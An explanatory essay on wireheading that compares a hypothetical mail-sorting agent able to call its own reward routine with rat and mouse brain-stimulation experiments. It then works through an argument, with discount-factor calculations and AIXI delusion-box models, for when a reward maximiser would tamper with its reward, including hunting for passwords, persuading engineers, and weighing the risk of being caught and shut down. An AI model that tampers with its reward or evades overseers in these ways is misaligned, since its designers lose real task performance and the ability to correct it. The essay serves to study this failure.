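# AI agents that can trigger their own reward: why they would do it, the rat analogy, and what makes it hard to prevent

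## What it means for a program to call its own reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a piece of code scores how well it did, and the program's later behaviour shifts towards whatever scored highly. Engineers have used the method on game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it on the large language models behind chatbots. The score, called the reward, stands in for something the designers care about, but a program can get a high reward without achieving that. One way is to gain access to the code that gives the reward and run it repeatedly without doing the task. This is self-stimulation, which most of the literature calls wireheading, a word from science fiction about people who run current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Writers on the subject usually compare it to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever for the same effect.

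Whether a program's call to its own reward function is a failure depends on where the resulting number goes, because many well-behaved programs make the same call routinely.

### An agent that sorts mail

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the usual setup. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Barto's shorter article, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the two interact in a series of time steps. At each step, the agent receives some description of the current state and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single real number, and faces a new state.

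A program that sorts mail, for example, receives images of the envelopes in each batch of letters. Those images are its observation, the part of the state it can access. Its action is to send each letter to a tray, and its policy is the rule that determines its action from its observation. After the letters are sorted, a scanner photographs the trays, and the code gives the program 1 point if every letter in the batch went to the right tray and 0 otherwise.

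The sorter's long-run score is its return, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually a discount factor, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. It is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ at 0.9, a point for the next batch counts in full, a point for the batch after that counts 0.9, and the one after that 0.81. A sorter that never makes a mistake has a return of 10, since the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and one that gets four batches in five right can expect a return of 8. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses the same series for an agent that collects a maximum reward of 1 at every step.

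Africa and Ting train their models with REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning methods. After the agent acts and receives a reward, the method subtracts a running average of past rewards, then adjusts the policy to make the action more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the sorter has been averaging a reward of 0.6. A correctly filed batch gives 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and the update strengthens the choices behind it. A misfiled batch gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the update weakens them. The actual trays affect this calculation only through the reward. Other agents plan by predicting what would follow from each possible action and taking the one with the highest predicted return. Many agents both learn from reward and plan.

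In outline the whole system is a few lines long (`total` is a plain sum here, without the discount):

```
reward_function(scan):
    if every letter in scan is in its right tray: return 1
    otherwise: return 0

reward_routine(scan):
    r = reward_function(scan)
    total = total + r
    update_policy(r)

for each batch:
    action = policy(batch)
    file_letters(batch, action)
    reward_routine(scan_trays())
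```

### Getting a number back and getting credit

`reward_function` is what programmers would call a pure function. It takes a scan, returns a number and changes nothing else in the system. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes an implemented reward function as something with well-defined input–output behaviour that turns information about the state into a real number. The paper adds that anyone can query it at will, because its input is only a string of bits. The sorter could call it ten thousand times a second, on a scan of a perfect rack or an empty one, and would gain only knowledge of what its designers reward.

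Planning agents depend on being able to call their reward function without receiving any reward. Before filing an envelope with a smudged postcode, the mail-sorting agent might predict the scan that would follow from choosing each of two trays, then call `reward_function` on both predicted scans to compare them. In one safeguard that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent uses such calls to judge simulated futures with its current reward function. They trace this design to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

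`reward_routine` is a different matter. Suppose that the sorter, besides moving letters, can run commands on the computer that holds this code, and compare two commands it might run:

```
reward_function(picture_of_a_perfect_rack)
reward_routine(picture_of_a_perfect_rack)
```

`reward_function` and `reward_routine` both compute the number 1, but only a call to `reward_routine` changes the total and the policy. It adds a point to the total, and the update strengthens whatever the sorter did just before the point arrived, which was to run the command. The sorter can make a thousand such calls between batches and gain a thousand points without moving a letter.

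Self-stimulation means that an agent directly causes the system to credit it with reward when the event that the designers meant to reward has not happened. The credited reward must enter either the total that the agent maximises or the update that shapes its policy. If the sorter changed the score on a display in the supervisor's office, it would mislead the supervisor but collect no reward, unless the code read the score back from that display. The intended event must also be absent. Engineers might let the sorter run `reward_routine` itself at the end of each batch, to save writing a separate supervisor program. This would be careless, but it would not be self-stimulation as long as each call followed a correctly filed batch.

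The definition doesn't depend on motive. A programmer could accidentally cause self-stimulation by writing a planner that scores its imagined racks with `reward_routine` instead of `reward_function`, so that the sorter collects points for mail it has only imagined.

The textbook account rules this out by convention. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto allow that an agent may know a good deal about how its rewards depend on its actions and still not know how to solve its task. But they always place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable way to draw the boundary between agent and environment, and most of the mathematics assumes it, but it does not stop the sorter from using the command line. In practice, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the reward function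 is typically a program on some nearby computer, and whether the agent can reach it depends on how that computer is set up.

### The word "wireheading"

The word "wirehead" goes back to Larry Niven's science fiction. In his novella *The Organleggers* (*Galaxy*, January 1969, later retitled *Death by Ecstasy*), a former asteroid miner is found dead in his apartment with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centres of his brain. *Novella Review* (2025), an essay on the story, says it calls the person a "current" addict and the device a "droud", so "wirehead" itself may have first appeared in a later story in the series. AISafety.info, an introductory site, traces the term directly to the rat experiments rather than to Niven, as do Africa and Ting. The two accounts are similar, since Niven's stories also refer to the rats.

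Researchers have never agreed on what counts as wireheading. AISafety.info defines it as direct stimulation of an agent's reward mechanism, which is close to the definition above, but notes that the word is also used for an AI that does this to people, such as one that has the goal of making humans happy and drugs them with heroin. That is a different problem, because the agent is pursuing its goal and the damaged reward system belongs to someone else. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the word to agents that raise their own satiation signal, a reward modelled on the relief of a bodily need, without solving the task. Most of the disagreement, though, is about whether the word covers cases involving sensors or badly written rules.

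### A reward rule that pays for the wrong thing

The best-known misbehaving agent in the field earned its reward by playing a game, not by triggering the reward itself. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress towards the finish. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained on the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

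Every one of those points was genuine, because the boat hit a target, the game registered the hit, and the score went up as the game's programmers intended. The mistake was treating the score as a measure of racing. DeepMind (2020) similarly describes the case as a badly chosen shaping reward, which is a reward for steps along the way to the goal. Rewarding the boat for hitting targets changed what the best policy was.

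The mail sorter could go wrong like this without touching any code. Its rule gives one point per batch, so if the sorter can decide what counts as a batch, it can split five hundred letters into five hundred batches of one and get five hundred points instead of one. The letters would all still be in the right trays. The designers can fix this by giving points per letter, but a better rule wouldn't stop the sorter from calling `reward_routine` with a picture of its own choosing, which could show a million letters. Africa and Ting likewise argue that exploiting a poor specification calls for a better specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. They still count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, the broad term for getting high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Everitt and colleagues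 prefer to keep the two separate, and define reward tampering as improper influence on the reward process itself, which excludes the boat race.

The boat example makes the line between exploiting a game and tampering with its reward look sharper than it is. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. To the agent, these would be button presses that lead to a higher number, like the circles in the lagoon. They count as tampering because people regard one part of the machine as the game and another as the scorekeeper. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard mathematical model, which has only states, actions and rewards, doesn't distinguish tampering with the reward function from any other route to a high reward. The designers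 have to specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions they trust it, so the definition of self-stimulation depends on what they meant. This seems unavoidable, and harmless in most real systems, where it is not hard to tell the trays from the code that scores them.

### Cases near the edge

Suppose the sorter has no access to the command line but does have a robot arm, which it uses to hold a photograph of a perfectly filed rack in front of the scanner. The usual code calls the reward routine at the usual moment, and the sorter receives 1 point while the letters are still in a heap. Among many similar examples in the literature, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. They also imagine an agent in a toy grid that in effect tapes little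 pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the general case with a "delusion function" *d*. The world produces a true inner reward, *d* transforms it, and the agent receives only the result. If the agent has altered its sensor so that *d* always gives 1, the inner reward no longer affects the reward the agent receives.

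Everitt and Hutter count this as wireheading, which they define as subverting either evidence or reward. So does *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration that includes a grid with a tile where an agent can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The later paper by Everitt and colleagues reports a narrower use of "wireheading", for tampering with the reward program or its output, and treats false input as a separate problem. It notes that false input is also a way of gaming the rule, so this problem is not fully distinct from the boat race either.

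The stricter usage fits the terms here. The sorter with the photograph has tampered with its reward channel, the whole path from the trays to the credited number, by feeding a false image to the code that does the crediting. It has not credited itself. This matters in practice because locking the command line stops direct calls but not the photograph trick. If the sorter reads addresses through the same scanner, covering the lens also blinds it, which a direct call would not do. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which shares its observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them informative. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

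When a model grades its own work, it is harder to tell from its behavior whether it is stimulating itself. Africa and Ting had language models write a summary and then give it a grade between 0 and 1. In one arrangement, the grade was the reward. In another, the model followed the same two steps with the same prompt, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality and the grade had no effect on it. Suppose the model writes a poor summary and grades it 1 under both arrangements. Where the grade is the reward, writing "1" does what `reward_routine` does, and the model is rewarded for a good summary it didn't write. Where the grade doesn't affect the reward, it is just a wrong opinion, and writing it is no more self-stimulation than calling `reward_function` and reading the result. A model that can set its own reward isn't necessarily stimulating itself, either. If it writes a good summary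 and grades it correctly, it is rewarded for what the designers wanted to reward, though this depends entirely on the model grading accurately.

The last case is a sorter that files mail only because filing earns points, and that might drop the letters on the floor the moment the points stopped. By the definition it is doing nothing wrong, since each point follows a correctly filed batch and comes through the code that the designers wrote for the purpose. People sometimes feel that it is already halfway to wireheading, because it pursues the reward and not the mail. But as long as filing is the only thing that earns points, an observer could not tell it from a sorter that aims more directly at tidy trays. For this sorter, filing is what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal, an event that the agent can cause and that raises the reward it observes. Running `reward_routine` by hand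 also meets both conditions as soon as the sorter can reach it.

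## The rat experiments and how far the analogy holds

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, accidentally gave a rat something close to what the mail sorter gets when it can run its own reward routine. A graduate student, Peter Milner, had shown him how to implant electrodes in rats' brains. Olds wanted to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, and he began by checking whether rats would seek current there, avoid it or ignore it.

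Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes how Olds tested his equipment one Sunday morning. He put a rat in an open box and gave its brain quarter-second shocks with a hand-held button. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. In a 1956 *Scientific American* article that Thompson quotes, Olds explained that an electrode had missed its target and landed in a nerve pathway from the part of the brain associated with smell. By the second day, he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

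Olds then tested the stimulation against food. After 24 hours without eating, the rat went onto a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of each arm, and he stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the mash.

Olds and Milner (1954) announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. "Positive reinforcement" means only that an event makes the behaviour that led to it more frequent. The rats' behaviour showed this directly, but whether they enjoyed the current is a separate and harder question.

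### The pedal and the grid

In the first tests, Olds decided when the rat got its shock. He soon let the rats decide, using a box that *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes in detail. When a rat stepped on a pedal, current ran through a pair of silver wires into its brain for at most half a second. To get more, the rat had to release the pedal and press it again. Only the rat switched on the current, and the pedal never produced any other reward.

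Olds needed to know how often a rat would press the pedal without any current. He had placed it where a rat would press it when looking out of the only opening in the box, so the animals pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. They pressed at least 200 times in the first hour when the current was rewarding, and two or three times in the whole experiment when it was punishing.

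With the electrode in one of the most effective places, a rat learned to use the pedal within a minute or two. After the first shock it sniffed in all the corners and handled whatever lay in its path until it hit the pedal again. After the second or third press it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. The highest rates, around 7,000 presses an hour, came from a site in the midbrain. Rates near 5,000 were common at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and thirst. One rat with an electrode further forward in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and carried on at the same rate.

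The pedal pressing could have been some kind of spasm, with the current forcing the leg down again. Olds tested that by making rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. He compared them with rats that ran the same maze for food, and both groups had gone 24 hours without eating. By the end, the rats running for current were as fast as the others and had learned the route almost as quickly. They also got faster on their first run of each day, which a spasm can't explain because they had not yet had any current that day. That run took them over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three.

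Olds also measured how much pain a rat would accept. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another, and could keep going back and forth this way. The experimenters raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats running for food after a day without eating. Olds concluded that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

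### Electrode sites, satiation and starvation

The popular version of these experiments, in which a rat with a wire in its brain presses the lever until it dies, is partly true but leaves out most of what Olds found.

The effect depended on where the electrode was and how strong the current was. In an early attempt to sample the rat brain at random, Olds and his colleagues implanted 76 electrodes. Rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided the current at 11, which leaves 29 where it made no difference. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, reports that rats would press 10,000 times an hour to stimulate the side of the hypothalamus but only about 500 times an hour for areas of cortex connected with smell. In the middle of the hypothalamus, the rate of pressing dipped as the current rose, which Olds attributed to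 the current spreading to neighbouring cells where it was punishing.

Some rats became satiated. One with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. Olds saw no such satiation in rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, which kept pressing for as long as they physically could. The rat that pressed for 26 hours was in this group, though it did eventually stop to sleep.

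Hunger and hormones could also change how much a rat wanted the current. With the electrode at one site and the current low, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full. A castrated rat with an electrode elsewhere in the brain would not press even for 55 microamperes when its testosterone was low, but pressed readily for 15 after Olds injected it with the hormone. Olds suspected that the reward system was made up of smaller systems for food, sex and other needs, and that an electrode could land in any of them.

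Rats also gave up when the pedal stopped working. Olds recalled in 1956 that when he cut the current, his first rat in the box pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. It started again when he turned the current back on and gave it one free shock. The rat could clearly tell when pressing was pointless. Its giving up doesn't show that the current was weak, since it had been pressing every five seconds for half an hour.

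The starvation stories come mainly from later work. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg, a former student of Olds, published an experiment with J. Lindy in which rats on restricted food could press a bar to eat while rewarding stimulation was also available. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, summarise this and related studies as showing that rats would choose stimulation over food even to the point of starvation. But they add that the design was complicated and involved specific periods of food deprivation, and that Routtenberg later got similar results without any brain stimulation, from rats that lived in running wheels on a restricted feeding schedule. The feeding schedule must therefore account for much of the starvation. A rat can starve with its appetite intact if it can eat only at certain times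 and strongly wants to do something else at those times.

Furlanetti and colleagues then stimulated 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, a bundle of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus and is among the most rewarding places to put an electrode. Food was always available. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6 percent of their weight, but they regained it within 16 to 25 days of the start of stimulation, with the current still on.

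The paper seems to overstate its result when it presents it as an unambiguous refutation of the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. The researchers controlled the current, so a rat could walk over to its food without losing any stimulation, whereas a rat at a lever had to stop pressing to eat. Furlanetti and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their result shows that current in this pathway doesn't stop rats from eating when they can have both food and stimulation. It doesn't show what a rat will do when it has to choose, which is the case that matters for an agent dividing its time between its task and triggering its own reward.

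### Pleasure and wanting

The rat experiments don't clearly show that brain stimulation is pleasurable. A rat that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour will work hard for the current, but its pressing rate doesn't measure how it feels. Early researchers nevertheless thought they had found the brain's "pleasure centres", and science fiction portrays wireheads as blissful.

Doctors have implanted similar electrodes in people as a treatment, and people can describe the effect. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* collects several of these reports but notes that there were few. Electrodes that the doctors believed were in the most rewarding pathway produced "extreme euphoria". Others, in areas where rats press less often, relieved pain and gave a feeling of well-being. Several patients with electrodes towards the front of the brain said they wanted to marry the investigator. These reports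 make it hard to deny that stimulation is sometimes pleasant, but they don't show that rats keep pressing the pedal because of the pleasure.

Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, argue that the current drives an animal to seek things. They note that the kinds of stimulation animals will work for also make them walk about more, sniff more and work harder for other rewards. A satisfied animal would presumably do less of this. Olds's description fits their account rather well, since the first thing his rats did after a shock was search the box. The rats that Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated continuously also moved around much more than usual for the first few days.

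The neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) draws a more general distinction in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* between "wanting", which is a pull towards a reward and depends on dopamine-related systems in the brain, and "liking", which is the pleasure of the reward itself. Dopamine is a chemical that certain brain cells release, and the medial forebrain bundle carries the fibres of many of these cells. Berridge argues that wanting can occur without liking, so a person with an addiction may feel a strong pull towards a drug without a matching desire for it on reflection. If so, an electrode in the dopamine system could make a rat intensely want to press again without making the presses enjoyable.

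Berridge cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. This is good evidence that people can pursue a reward without consciously enjoying it. But it doesn't quite separate wanting from liking in his sense, because he uses both words for processes that may be unconscious. It also doesn't settle the question for rats, which can't report what they feel. Current may mainly relieve distress or give pleasure at some electrode sites, and mainly produce a drive to press again at others. The Michigan review offers some support for this, since it reports that stimulation at the best sites tended to make rats more active, while stimulation in the cortical areas often made them less active.

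### Mice that can choose between light and food

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, so Olds had difficulty telling which cells were responsible. Researchers can now target dopamine cells. They use a virus to give these cells a light-sensitive protein, run an optical fibre into a mouse's brain, and let the mouse press a lever for pulses of laser light that make the cells fire.

In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) let mice that were not hungry choose between light stimulation and a drop of tasty fat solution. A signal indicated which reward was available, a lever came out, and the reward followed five seconds after the mouse pressed it. In some trials both levers came out, and the mouse could have only one reward. With a short stimulation of ten light pulses, 27 of 68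 mice mostly chose the fat, 13 mostly chose the light and 28 had no clear preference.

When Pascoli and colleagues increased the stimulation from ten pulses to 150 for 27 of the mice, 14 switched from the fat to the light, and seven that already preferred the light stayed with it. The other six still chose a drop of fat over direct activation of their dopamine cells, which is about as close as anyone has come to a clean reward signal in an animal.

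The researchers then added the risk of a mild foot shock when mice chose the light. Of 27 mice that had all preferred the long stimulation to fat, 18 switched to the fat and nine kept choosing the light. In a larger test that did not offer fat, every third stimulation came with a shock. Of 124 mice, 52 persisted and 72 gave up or cut back sharply. Among mice that still chose the light over fat despite the risk of a shock, 86 percent also persisted in the second test. Some agreement is to be expected, because both tests measure how a mouse responds when the light comes with a shock.

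*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division among mice. The mice poked their noses into a hole to get the light, and again every third stimulation brought a shock. Nineteen mice kept going and 19 quickly cut back. The two groups had worked about equally hard for the light when the researchers kept raising the number of pokes it required, and they reacted equally quickly to a hot plate. Neither the appeal of the light nor general sensitivity to pain seems to explain the difference.

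Yang and colleagues found that the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps animals respond to threats, was less active during the shocks in the mice that persisted. When they used a drug to reduce its activity in another group, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20. Increasing its activity in a third group had a smaller effect, lowering the number from 12 of 24 to 7 of 24. This suggests that mice gave up the light because they registered the shock as a threat, and that the mice that carried on registered it less strongly.

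The two studies disagree on whether mice that stimulate themselves more beforehand are more likely to persist despite shocks. In Yang's experiment, the persistent mice had already been giving themselves more light stimulation before any shocks, and the researchers suggest that pressing had become more of a habit for them. Pascoli and colleagues found no such relation. In both studies, only some of the mice kept pressing a lever connected to the dopamine system despite the shocks.

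### The rat beside the mail sorter

The parts of the experiment correspond fairly neatly to the parts of the program:

| Rat in the pedal box | Mail sorter with a command line |
|---|---|
| Electrode and wires into the brain | Access to the computer that holds the reward code |
| Stepping on the pedal | Calling `reward_routine` |
| The brain's reward system | `reward_routine`, which adds to the total and updates the policy |
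| Food | A correctly filed batch |
| The taste and smell of food | The scan of the trays |

What carries over is that a signal can come apart from the thing it normally marks. A hungry rat that finds mash gets signals from its mouth and stomach, and its brain strengthens whatever it did to find the mash. The current produces the strengthening without the mash, just as the sorter's own call to `reward_routine` earns the point without the mail. The rat on the T-shaped platform is probably the best illustration, since real food lay a short walk beyond the place where it stopped. (A rat drinking artificially sweetened water is more like the sorter that holds a photograph in front of its scanner, because the sense organs are still involved and it is their input that misleads.)

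The analogy is imperfect even here, because whether a program is stimulating itself depends on what its designers meant the reward to indicate, and nobody designed the rat. Saying that taste is there to indicate nutrition is shorthand for the fact that animals whose brains rewarded them for eating tended to survive.

The light experiments complicate the comparison of where the signal enters. In Pascoli's mice, the arrival of a drop of fat at first caused a burst of dopamine. As the mice learned to expect the drop, that burst disappeared and another appeared at the cue announcing it. This resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected. A sorter trained with REINFORCE similarly subtracts its average reward from each new one. If it calls `reward_routine` until its average is 1, each further call gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the update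 changes nothing.

The laser acts directly on the cells that seem to carry this difference, so the burst at delivery never faded, however well the mice predicted it. The closest equivalent in the program would be to replace the result of the subtraction in `update_policy` with +0.4 every time. A simple learning program would then keep strengthening the same action for as long as the replacement continued. One theory of addiction predicts roughly the same in animals, with the signal for the drug steadily gaining value. Pascoli and colleagues tested this by giving 29 mice more than 500 extra trials with the short stimulation over about a month. The dopamine response to the signal did not grow, and mice that had been undecided moved slightly towards the fat. Something in the mouse limits the effect, and the program has no such limit unless someone writes one.

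The analogy does not depend on the sorter feeling pleasure. Kesner and colleagues define a reward as whatever sets off approach behaviour and reinforces it, with no mention of experience. The sorter's point fits that definition well enough if the sorter acts to get it, whether or not the sorter can feel anything. Pleasure may well be unnecessary to explain the rat's behaviour too.

Bodily needs are a larger difference. Kesner and colleagues say there is no evidence that the body regulates brain stimulation as it does food, where hunger creates the demand and eating ends it. Olds's results complicate this a little, since hunger and hormones changed how often some of his rats pressed. But the stimulation did not feed the rats, and they still needed to eat and sleep, which gave them reasons to stop that the sorter lacks. Calling `reward_routine` takes almost no effort, and the thousandth call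 adds as much to the total as the first.

The light released about the same amount of dopamine in mice that preferred it as in mice that preferred fat, and the mice were nearly identical genetically. Pascoli and colleagues found that the dopamine response to the signals announcing each reward predicted a mouse's choice much better than the response to the reward itself. They take the response to the signals to reflect how much that mouse values the reward. The stimulation is therefore one influence on a mouse's decision, along with food, fear of shocks and whatever else the mouse has learned. A program that compares its options only by total reward counts a point from a call exactly as much as a point from the mail.

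The rats could trigger their own reward only because Olds gave them the means. He opened the skull, screwed the electrode holder to it and put the pedal under the only window in the box. The mail sorter's reward code, by contrast, has to exist for the sorter to be trained, and it runs on a computer that the sorter may already be using. The sorter therefore has a way to trigger its own reward unless somebody blocks it.

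A rat could not know what the pedal did until it had stepped on it by chance, usually while looking out of the box, and felt the current. A program that learns purely by trial and error is in much the same position, because it has to come across the call to `reward_routine` before it can learn what the call does. But a program that can read its own code and predict the result of running it could work out what the call would bring before ever making it.

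## The argument that a reward maximiser will choose to reward itself

A mail sorter that plans can compare filing the next batch with running `reward_routine` by hand. The argument that it would choose the calls has five premises:

1. The agent takes the course of action with the highest predicted return.
2. Some course of action open to it runs the reward routine without the task.
3. The agent predicts that running the routine would credit it with reward.
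4. It expects more reward from the calls than from the task.
5. The costs of getting and using access, including any risk that someone switches the agent off, don't cancel the difference.

If all five premises are true, the agent will reward itself. It needn't dislike the task or misunderstand what its designers wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls reward tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. But any of the premises can be false.

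The argument requires the agent to predict its return from the reward that the system will actually credit to it. A planner that instead scored the trays it imagines with today's `reward_function` would give 0 to a future of constant calls and unfiled letters, so it would decline the calls. The argument is also about an agent that maximises reward, and researchers dispute whether the usual training methods produce such agents.

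A sorter that can only move letters between trays cannot call the routine, but one with a command line can. A sorter without permission to run the routine might still try to trigger it in several steps, by looking for a password or by writing to an engineer with a plausible reason for running a script. Removing the direct call defeats the argument only if the sorter has no indirect way to get the same result.

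An agent that has neither read the routine's code nor run it has to guess what the routine does, and a wrong guess can stop it from ever trying the routine. In one *AIXIjs* experiment, a planning agent starts out believing that the squares next to it are very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points at every step forever. It loses only 1 point a step by waiting in its corner, so it waits there for the whole run, although the grid contains no traps. This choice is sound given the agent's beliefs, but waiting never produces the evidence that would change them. A sorter that expects unfamiliar commands to crash the machine could avoid running `reward_routine` for the same reason.

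The calls also have to give more reward than the task. If the sorter already received the largest possible reward at every step by filing mail, the calls could add nothing. Few tasks give that much reward, since most take time and sometimes go wrong. Raising the reward for a filed batch wouldn't remove the calls' advantage, because a call with a picture of a perfect rack runs the same routine and gets the same higher reward.

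### How much the calls are worth

Suppose that a batch takes the sorter ten steps, that it never makes a mistake, and that its discount factor γ is 0.99. Filing mail earns it a point at step 10, another at step 20, and so on, so its return is

0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹ + 0.99²⁹ + … = 0.99⁹ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.55

If the agent can call `reward_routine` once per step, which is a modest assumption for a computer, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

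The gap is large enough to make a long search for access worthwhile. If the sorter has to search for *n* steps and earns nothing in that time, the calls are worth 0.99ⁿ × 100 to it at the start. That comes to 9.62 for a search of 233 steps and 9.52 for one of 234, so 233 is the longest search that beats filing. The sorter would leave 23 batches unfiled during that search. With γ at 0.9 the limit falls to 26 steps, and at 0.999 it rises to about 2,300. A sorter with a very low γ still makes the call if it can do so at once, but it won't search.

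These figures assume that the search always works. Suppose now that it takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability *p*, and that the sorter goes back to filing if it fails. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the attempt is worth

0.605 × (100*p* + 9.55(1 − *p*))

This is more than 9.55 whenever *p* is above about 7 percent. If engineers switch the sorter off for good when it fails, the second term disappears and the threshold rises to about 16 percent.

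The engineers might also notice after the sorter has succeeded. If they have a chance *h* of permanently switching it off at each step, and it has access from the start, the calls are worth 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − *h*)). A 1 percent chance per step cuts their value from 100 to about 50. At 10 percent they are worth 9.2, slightly less than filing.

| What the sorter faces | It chooses the calls if |
|---|---|
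| A search that is certain to work | the search takes at most 233 steps |
| A 50-step search, then back to filing if it fails | the chance of success is above 7% |
| A 200-step search, then back to filing if it fails | the chance of success is above 68% |
| A 50-step search, then permanent shutdown if it fails | the chance of success is above 16% |
| Immediate access, with a risk of permanent shutdown after each call | the risk is below 9.6% per step |
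| A 50-step search that is certain to work, with the same risk afterwards | the risk is below 5.4% per step |

To deter a sorter that already has access, the engineers would therefore have to catch it within about ten calls on average, and the sorter would have to expect this. They would also have to end its reward when they caught it. If they only closed the gap and put it back to work, it would lose nothing by trying, because even one call earns a point and delays the filing by only one step.

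The table assumes that a sorter runs no risk of shutdown if it files mail. If the sorter expects its engineers to replace it next week whatever it does, the threat of shutdown does less to deter it from rewarding itself.

### AIXI and the delusion box

The sorter in these calculations already knows how long a search takes and how much reward a call gives. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has to learn these things from experience. It treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. It considers every possible program, discards those that would have produced something different from what it has seen, and gives each remaining one a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. After a hundred batches of mail, "a point for every correct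 batch" would get more weight than "a point for every correct batch until Friday, then nothing", because it can be written as a shorter program. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs with these weights.

No real computer could run AIXI, since the computer would have to check infinitely many programs. Researchers use AIXI to study what an agent would do if it were not limited by its ability to predict. *AIXIjs* describes it as a model of a maximally intelligent agent, but notes that other researchers have shown that it can explore too little and do badly with an unlucky choice of starting weights.

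Standard AIXI sits outside the world and can't interfere with its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI a way to interfere and asked which of them would use it. Their "delusion box" works like Everitt and Hutter's delusion function *d*, but it can alter everything the agent observes, not only its reward. At every step, the agent acts in the inner environment, which is the world behind the box, and supplies a program that the box runs on the observation. The box initially passes everything through unchanged.

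Ring and Orseau compared four types of agent, all of which use the same rule to value a history *h* of actions and observations:

v(h) = w·u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o)

The utility u(h) is how much the agent values what has just happened, and w is the weight it gives to that moment. The rest of the formula is the value of the best next action *a*, averaged over the observations *o* that might follow, each weighted by its probability ρ. The types differ only in u and w.

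For the reinforcement-learning agent, u is the latest reward, which arrives as part of the observation. The agent can have the box replace every reward with 1, the maximum. This is reward tampering, and it has the same result as calling `reward_routine`.

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would earn the full reward by honest work in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

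P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

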